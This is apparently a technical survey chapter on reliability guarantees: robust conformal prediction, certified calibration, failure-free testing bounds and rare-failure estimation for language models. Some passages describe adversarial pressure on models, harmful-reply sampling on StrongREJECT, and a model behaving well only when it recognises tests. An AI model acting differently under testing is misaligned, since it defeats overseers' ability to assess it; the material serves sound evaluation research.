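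$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

In the example, each dialect message has a weight of 10 and every other message has a weight of about 0.91. These uneven weights make the estimate about as noisy as an unweighted estimate from 55% as many cases. Weighting also can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the held-out data.

Second, the relation between input and answer can change. A phrase that was harmless last month may become a threat after a violent event, and the same message then needs a different label. If the mix of messages stays the same, every weight is 1 and weighting the old examples changes nothing, so the developer needs new labels.

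Third, someone can choose inputs to cause an error. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that published attacks shift models' confidence substantially, sometimes without changing their accuracy. An attacker can also respond to each correction, so there is no fixed population from which to collect new labels or compute weights. A guarantee therefore has to cover the worst case within a threat model.

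### Robust prediction sets

For images, the usual threat model contains every image within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_2 \le r\}$$

The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the image's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Within a radius of 0.25, an attacker can change one value by a quarter of its range, or all of them by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. People would probably not notice the second change.

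A robust prediction set contains the right answer with the chosen probability, whichever permitted change the attacker makes:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X') \text{ for every } X' \in B_r(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, describe the standard way to build one.

1. Compute the threshold $\hat q$ from unaltered labelled cases, as in split conformal prediction.
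2. For a new input, which an attacker may have altered, find a lower limit on the score that each answer could have had on the original input.
3. Return every answer whose lower limit is at most $\hat q$.

If the ordinary set for the original input contains the right answer, the robust set for the altered input must contain it too, so the attack can't push coverage below the target.

In the moderation example from the first section, the cutoff was a probability of 0.38, and the set {benign, harassment} left out "threat" at 0.14 and "self-harm" at 0.03. If no permitted change can move a probability by more than 0.10, the robust cutoff is 0.28 and the set stays the same. If changes can move a probability by as much as 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0.13 and the set also includes "threat". If they can move it by as much as 0.40, the cutoff falls below zero and every message gets all four labels.

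The sets are therefore useful only if the developer can prove a tight limit on how far the score can move. Randomised smoothing is one way to do so. It runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and records the share $p$ of copies on which an answer passes a fixed cutoff. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change of size $r$ or less can push this share below

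$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, the limit is 78%. The formula holds for any model, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered input overlap so much that no model can treat the two groups very differently.

Early smoothing methods needed about 10,000 model runs per input to estimate these shares precisely, while Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needs about 150. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to a single run by applying the formula to coverage instead of to each score. To guarantee 90% coverage within a radius of 0.25, the method adds noise once to each image and aims for 96.3% coverage on unaltered images. With a large vision model on one graphics processor, it takes about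 33 seconds to process 1,000 images from the ImageNet collection. Running the model 128 times per image would take 71 minutes.

The table gives average set sizes for smaller vision models at a target of 90%, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Radius | Coverage needed on unaltered images | CIFAR-10 set size (of 10) | ImageNet set size (of 1,000) | ImageNet sets with at most 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 | 14 | 43% |
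| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 | 275 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | not reported | 1,000 | 0% |

The jump to all ten CIFAR-10 classes at a radius of 0.75 is due to the small sample. With fewer than 369 labelled images, the method can't exclude any class at the coverage needed there, and the experiment used about 200. More labels would help, but in the ImageNet column the sets become too large to be useful long before they include every class.

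The single-run guarantee also holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. The sets vary more from run to run than those of methods that use many copies.

In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) avoid random noise by training networks in which changing the input by $\varepsilon$ changes any score by at most $L\varepsilon$, for a known constant $L$. Subtracting $L\varepsilon$ from every score then gives the robust set with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, with a radius of only 0.02, their sets contained 111 classes on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. An older smoothing method with 1,024 runs took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 classes. However, Zargarbashi and colleagues report smaller sets on CIFAR-10 for their single-run method than for this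 approach. Networks based on attention, which include most current language models, generally have no such constant $L$, so the approach can't be applied to them directly.

A developer who wants to keep ordinary, smaller sets can instead measure how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues take fresh labelled cases, count those in which the right answer would stay in the set under the worst permitted change, and allow for sampling error. If it would stay in 4,000 of 5,000 sets, their formula guarantees about 77% coverage under attack with 99.99% statistical confidence. The guarantee holds for all sizes of permitted change at once, with a separate count for each. They also found a mathematical error in the corresponding guarantees of two earlier papers, which had not used separate data for this check.

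Another option is to attack the held-out cases before computing the threshold. Qian and Xing (2025) show in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that this can keep coverage close to its target (for example, between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%) over a range of small attack strengths. A stronger attack on the held-out cases shifts that range of strengths without widening it, so the developer still has to guess roughly how strong the real attack will be.

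### Certified calibration

Limits on how far each confidence score can move also limit how badly calibrated a system can become under attack. Emde and colleagues start from two guarantees for each image: no permitted change alters the predicted label, and the confidence stays between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The Brier score is then highest when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

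$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\,:\,\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

Suppose an attacker can shift each confidence of the three-level system from the first section by up to 5 percentage points. This can raise the Brier score from 0.1425 to at most 0.170. The expected calibration error (ECE) can rise much more, from 0.060 to 0.302 with 20 equal-width bins. If the attacker lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, they land in different bins and no longer offset each other.

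The worst-case ECE is harder to compute in general, because each answer could fall into any of several bins and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of answers. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver that finishes within minutes. It finds a combination with a very high ECE, but not necessarily the highest, so the true maximum could exceed the computed value, which cannot happen with the Brier limit.

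The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model provably gets right under every permitted change. The last two columns compare ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, with the better of two new versions whose attacks target calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, ordinary training | Worst ECE found, new training |
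|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

At a radius of 0.5, even the better model's confidence could be off by 41 percentage points on average, which is too much for it to guide decisions. The calibration figures also leave out images whose predicted label an attack might change. Certification takes a lot of computation because it uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, the new training methods improved the result by only 1–2%.

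Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a much cheaper method for medical images that works on any trained classifier whose gradients are available. For each confidence bin, it limits the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under attack to

$$\text{measured gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L_k R,$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled images in the bin, $R$ is the radius and $L_k$ estimates how steeply confidence can change with the input. The middle term allows for sampling error. With 200 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, it alone adds 9.6 percentage points.

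This limit is not a strict guarantee, because the method estimates $L_k$ from the slope at each original image, and confidence may change faster elsewhere within the radius. The middle term also covers only chance differences between samples, not the accuracy lost when an attack changes some answers.

The researchers therefore checked how often the limit held in practice, using a radius of 0.1 and eleven sets of medical images. On eight sets whose test images resembled the labelled ones, it held in 90–99% of bins. On the other three, where the images differed, one of the networks stayed within the limit in only 23–57% of bins. The limits were also loose. On the first eight sets, they typically differed from the measured gap by 30 to 60 percentage points, so it is less impressive that they usually held.

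### What a threat model for text could be

A robust guarantee assumes that the right answer is the same for every input in the threat model. Small changes to an image's colour values rarely alter what it shows, but deleting one word turns "I will not hurt you" into "I will hurt you". Even a threat model that permits only one edit can therefore include messages that need different labels. Someone can also rewrite a threat completely without changing its meaning, and a guarantee that covers only a few edits would not cover the new version.

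Methods for discrete data offer a starting point. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also consider inputs made of zeros and ones, with separate limits on how many of each an attacker may flip. They tested this on a network of scientific papers, where the attacker could add at most one feature and remove at most three per paper. If the features record which words a paper contains, this limits how many words an attacker can add or remove. But a list of words ignores their order, which matters in most messages.

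Replacing any two words of a 20-word message with words from a 50,000-word vocabulary gives about 475 billion possible variants. Randomized smoothing doesn't need to check them one by one, but the model has to answer well on randomly altered copies of the message, and random word changes can quickly destroy its meaning.

Ideally, the threat model would contain every rewrite that people judge to have the same meaning. No formula describes that set, so nobody can compute the worst case within it. A developer could instead convert texts into vectors and limit the distance between the original and its rewrites. This makes the calculation possible, but it is hard to know which rewrites fall within a given distance.

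Limiting which parts of the input an attacker controls may be more practical. For example, the question could stay fixed while messages from other AI systems change. The right answer then stays the same, and the threat model matches a real boundary in systems where several models exchange messages. However, the attacker can write anything in the part they control, so a limit on the score can't be derived from a small radius.

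### When other models agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su measured how messages from other models can affect prediction sets. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about school science and popular misconceptions. They calibrated the sets on models answering alone, with a coverage target of 90%. Then they showed each model messages in which other models appeared to give their answers, and asked questions again.

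When these other models unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When they unanimously gave the right answer or disagreed with each other, coverage rose to about 94%. With a target of 95%, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to about 86%. With a target of 99%, coverage did not fall, but only because the prediction sets contained nearly every option.

Overall coverage fell to 76% for the predictor that combined the four models, but in one band of low-confidence questions it fell from 87% to 47%. Monitoring only the overall figure would have underestimated the damage on the questions where the prediction sets were most needed. Averaging the models gave little protection because they all saw the same messages and tended to shift in the same direction.

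Only the models' scores changed, while the questions and their right answers stayed the same. Weighting by question therefore has no effect, since every weight is 1. Even if the messages are counted as part of the input, there is no fixed distribution from which to compute the weights, because an attacker who writes them can always change them again.

Using a separate threshold for each model didn't solve the problem either. With those thresholds, coverage under unanimous wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. Calibrating the combined predictor on answers given under the same pressure raised coverage to 90% overall and 84% in the low-confidence band, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This remedy works only if the developer can anticipate the pressure.

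High confidence did not indicate robustness. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, gave right answers an average probability of 88% when it answered alone, the highest of any model, but its coverage fell to 63% under pressure. The share of answers a model changed in response to the messages predicted lost coverage much better, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two groups of six models. Developers can measure this share before deployment. The typical correlation was weaker within single kinds of task, at −0.49, but it was at least as strong when the share was measured on one kind of task and coverage on another. All the models are small or medium-sized and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

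### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

An online method adjusts its threshold during deployment. A simple version makes this change after each prediction set:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. A miss makes later sets larger, and a success makes them slightly smaller. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds gives

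$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{miss}_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because the set contains every answer when the threshold is above 1 and no answers when it is below 0. The right-hand side is therefore at most $(1+\eta)/(\eta T)$ in absolute value. With a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 messages, the share of misses is within 0.21 percentage points of $\alpha$. This holds for any sequence of messages, including one from an attacker who reacts to the system.

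The guarantee covers only the average over time, so errors can still happen when they do the most harm. With a 90% target, the method may miss the right label on about 1,000 of the 10,000 messages, and these could include every threat. It also raises its threshold only after a miss, so starting from 0.62, it needs eight misses in a row before it can include a right answer whose score is 0.95.

This method requires feedback after each answer on whether the set was right, but a system that acts alone often never gets it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, August 2026) handles this case. On each round, its method either returns a prediction set or requests the right label, for example from a human reviewer, but never both. It requests labels at random, uses them to estimate how well each candidate threshold would have done so far, and favours the better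 ones.

If the method asks in a share $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds, the researchers' bound implies that expected coverage is at least

$$\beta - \frac{1 + 2\sqrt{\ln K}}{T^{1/3}},$$

where $\beta$ is a level that the developer chooses and $K$ is the number of candidate thresholds. Rounds in which the method asks for a label count as misses. With 100 thresholds and a million messages, it asks for about 10,000 labels, and expected coverage is at most 5.3 percentage points below $\beta$. With 10,000 messages, it asks for about 460 labels, but the possible shortfall is 25 points.

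Skalse and colleagues report that the method controlled both coverage and set size on adversarially rewritten safety prompts. However, their guarantee requires the whole sequence of prompts to be fixed in advance, so it covers an attacker who prepares the worst possible list but not one who watches the system and adapts.

The researchers also propose a version that tracks its own past coverage and adjusts the next period's target to bring overall coverage to the chosen level. If the overall target is 90% and estimated coverage so far is 97%, the next period's target is 83%, because that period is as long as all previous periods combined. High coverage in a quiet period therefore allows more misses later, even if the later inputs are more dangerous.

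## What failure-free testing shows about rare failures

An online method with a 90% target allows about one miss in ten. When a single mistake can kill someone, failures have to be far rarer, and a developer will usually hope to see none in testing. A "failure" can be any event the developer wants to rule out, such as the moderator labeling a threat benign with high confidence.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

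If a system passes all of $n$ independent tests, the Clopper–Pearson method described earlier gives a 95% upper bound on its failure probability $p$. For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a system that runs continuously with a constant failure rate, the rule uses hours of operation instead of the number of tests.

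| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand demands | 3,000 tests |
| One in a million demands | 3 million tests |
| $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Running the tests in the last row would still take 340 years with 1,000 copies in parallel. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the developer then needs almost 60% more tests to reach the same bound. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the first row requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

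Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that such a bound also requires that the checker recognise every failure and that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile.

### Why testing can't establish one failure in a billion hours

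Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009) derives a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour from this requirement in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible causes of catastrophe, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour for each cause keeps the expected number of catastrophes to about one.

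Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies tested in parallel would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

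Voting among separately written programs prevents fewer failures than it would if the programs failed independently. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The usual explanation, which *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* summarises, is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

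Testing can't rule out rare joint failures either. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet joint failures would be over 300 times as common as if the programs failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing finds the common faults first. In data from a command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

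Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether one could trust the simulation and the checker. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand, because what testing can establish depends on the system and the budget. Some requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B.

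### What regulated industries do instead

Regulators rely largely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. The aviation guideline DO-178B sets 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". The matching failure rates are about $10^{-5}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ per hour. Rushby asks how one additional objective could make failures a hundred times rarer. Good practice probably reduces faults, but as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, there is little hard evidence of how much.

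A backup system can make a higher failure rate acceptable for safety software. Sizewell B's software-based protection system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that the reactor's simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim than originally planned, so the limit for the software could be relaxed to one failure in 1,000 demands. The regulators accepted this new limit on design evidence, and extensive statistical testing later supported it.

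Aircraft often combine a complex program with a much simpler monitor that looks for dangerous states. Rushby describes how one can bound the chance that both fail by multiplying the probability that the complex program fails by the probability that the monitor contains any fault. A hard input makes two ordinary programs more likely to fail together, but it doesn't affect whether the monitor contains a fault. If the program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. An assessor still has to allow for mistakes that affect both estimates.

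A small monitor may also be simple enough for a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and Rushby considers wrong specifications the main source of failures in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Finally, an operator can start with limited use and expand it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly accepting a less strict requirement at first, which makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk. The expansion has to be gradual because, if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for a year without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another year without one.

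### How doubt about the argument comes to dominate

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, measures what such doubts cost. Suppose an assessor is sure to degree $1-x$ that the probability of failure on a demand is at most $y$, and won't say anything more. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system fails with probability exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and always fails if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

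$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

Suppose the target is $10^{-3}$ and the assessor has good evidence for a claim ten times stronger, $10^{-4}$. Solving $x + 10^{-4} - 10^{-4}x = 10^{-3}$ gives $x \approx 0.0009$, so the assessor must be 99.91% sure of the claim.

| How sure the assessor is | Worst case, claim of $10^{-4}$ | Worst case, claim of $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1001 | 0.1000 |
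| 99% | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 99.91% | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| 99.99% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

At 99% confidence, making the claim 100,000 times stronger lowers the worst case by only about 1%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Failure-free testing can quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure, because a system that always fails wouldn't pass even one test. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0005 per demand. Fifty failure-free demands lower the worst-case probability that the next demand fails from 0.0105 to 0.00057. By the same formula, an assessor who is 99% sure that the rate is at most $10^{-4}$ needs only four failure-free demands to meet a target of $10^{-3}$.

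Further tests never bring the worst case below $y$, because the method assumes that any system satisfying the claim fails with probability exactly $y$. The assessor can get below $y$ by assigning some probability to the software having no faults, which is plausible only for simple programs.

The result also concerns only the next demand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the worst-case chance of surviving many demands. After the four tests, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands without failure is about 90%, mainly because a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ gives an almost 10% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands.

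### When test results are not independent

Four tests suffice only if the assessor trusts them completely. The test cases might all be easy, or the checker might overlook the same failure every time. Either problem would make the results positively correlated, so a long run of tests without failure could be little more informative than a short one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to account for this possible correlation.

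In one example, software passes 100,000 tests. If an assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the software's failure probability is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

The next table applies their formula to an assessor who is initially 75% sure that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands. It shows how sure the assessor can be, in the worst case, that the software fails less than once in 10,000.

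| Failure-free tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

Confidence drops sharply in the last row partly because the method is pessimistic. It assumes that good software fails at a rate of exactly one in 100,000 demands, and such software would pass a million tests without failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. Tests that can't reveal failures would produce the same record almost every time, so they become the more likely explanation. An assessor who thought even lower failure rates were plausible would not lose confidence so fast.

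If the 75% belief is instead that the software has no faults at all, confidence never collapses, but it never exceeds 98.7%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the remaining doubt, but evidence about the tests themselves could, such as whether the checker catches deliberately planted failures. Even a few scattered failures can help in the long run, because they rule out perfectly correlated tests, which would either all pass or all fail.

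### What failure records leave out

Operators can also collect evidence from real use, which partly solves the problem of unrepresentative tests, but the records may lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and a log may record that it failed without recording which error it made. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean this level of detail, not how closely the data resemble future use.

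Their assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure of a chosen upper bound on its error rate. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the assessor considers the type of failure. After one failure following about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions, an assessor who considers the type needs about $10^{13}$ more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who ignores it would ask for about a thousandth as many.

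The difference is large because a monitor that meets its overall target might almost never make one particular type of error, so an error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target. The figure of $10^{13}$ assumes that each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. If the assessor can't justify any such minimum, no finite number of correct decisions restores the confidence. Ignoring the type of error is therefore not a cautious simplification, even when every other step of the calculation is cautious.

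The numbers are illustrative, and the study doesn't estimate how many accidents the monitor's errors would cause. It also assumes that investigators can tell whether each decision was right. When the monitor brakes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

### What carries over to language models

It is easy to run many tests on a language model. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time to the first failure falls to 1.3 years. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million prompts, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. Having a person check each answer for $20 would cost another $60 million.

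An automatic checker is cheaper but misses some failures. One of the judges described earlier missed 31.5% of unsupported claims. If a checker misses that share of failures at random, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.4/n$. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't replace testing many prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and extrapolates to sustained operation. This can measure how often a model fails on the prompts tested. But if failures depend mainly on the prompt, running each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times without a failure is closer to 1,000 independent tests than to a million. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to 0.3% than to three in a million.

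Open-ended inputs make the operational profile hard to specify. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's vendor, a programmer and a Python developer each need a different reliability figure, and that benchmark scores alone aren't enough to infer these figures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

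Suppose three million ordinary prompts produce no failure, and one prompt in a million concerns a certain dangerous subject. Only about three of the test prompts will have covered that subject, so the model's failure rate on it could be as high as 63%. If the subject later makes up one prompt in a thousand, the model could fail on it about once in every 1,600 prompts overall, although the tests had ruled out a failure rate above one in a million. An attacker can cause such a shift. Testers can sample dangerous prompts more often and correct for this with importance sampling, but only for dangers they can find.

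Software updates also limit how long evidence stays valid. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out that operating hours count only if the software does not change during them. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their 2026 results to the time between significant updates. Some extensions of the method carry evidence over to a new version if the assessor has grounds to believe that it is no worse. Such grounds may be hard to find for language models, because retraining can change behaviour on inputs it was not meant to affect.

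A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. If the assessor who is 99% sure of a failure rate of at most $10^{-4}$ assigns the remaining 1% entirely to the possibility that the model behaves well only in tests, the worst case still starts at 0.0101. But no number of passed tests would reduce it to 0.0009, as four did before, because a model that behaves well only in tests passes them all.

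If the model can recognise tests, the assessor needs evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour in them. A simple monitor outside the model can provide some protection if it can detect the dangerous output. Gradual deployment can also provide evidence, but a clean record in low-stakes use is weak evidence of how the model will behave in high-stakes use if it can tell the two apart.

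## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A system that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail once a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to explain why tiny failure rates matter now that people send language models billions of queries a day. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million failure-free tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low failure rates from far fewer runs of a model. All of these methods rely on an assumption about what the missing tests would have shown.

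### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The overall failure rate therefore depends on two things:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,r(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs, and $r(x)$ is the probability that a reply to it is a failure. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure, testers have to find that prompt, and repeating other prompts won't help. If every prompt causes a failure once in a million replies, testers can use any prompt and will see a failure if they repeat it often enough.

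Safety tests usually try many prompts once or a few times each. Angell and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply from each of five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

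| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single reply used the most likely token at each step (greedy sampling), while the 10,000 replies were sampled at random. A model that refuses almost every request when asked once can therefore still have a small chance of complying with each of most of those requests.

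Judging errors could inflate the figures in the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never did anything harmful. The judge's error rate is probably lower, because it flagged any of Olmo-3-7B's replies for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate on that model's replies could be at most about one in 50,000. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' replies.

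### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Testers sample replies from an altered model $q$ that gives harmful replies more often than the original model $p$. They weight each reply by how much less likely it is under the original:

$$r(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

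Here $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the sampled replies. In the exact sum, $q$ cancels and leaves the original model's failure probability. This works only if the altered model can give every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples will not include it. If an altered model gives the same reply 20% of the time, 500 samples will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies to be as precise.

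Now suppose the original model can also give a different harmful reply, with probability 0.0009, but the altered model gives it with probability only 0.0001. The true failure probability is then 0.001. In 95% of attempts, the second reply doesn't appear among the 500 samples, and the estimate stays near 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. If it appears once, its weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.018, 18 times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many attempts, but almost every one is badly wrong. A developer who saw the same low estimate several times in a row could easily trust it.

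Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by automatically choosing, for each model, an altered version that they expected to give precise estimates. The altered version was less likely to refuse but still similar to the original. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples.

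This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A reply with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing. One of the estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

Even an accurate estimate applies to only one prompt. When the researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for the riskiest rewording. The researchers checked the effect on a subset of 100 requests by sampling 100 replies per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 of the original requests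 and to 61 of their riskiest rewordings.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders often don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning and longer conversations, but haven't tried these extensions.

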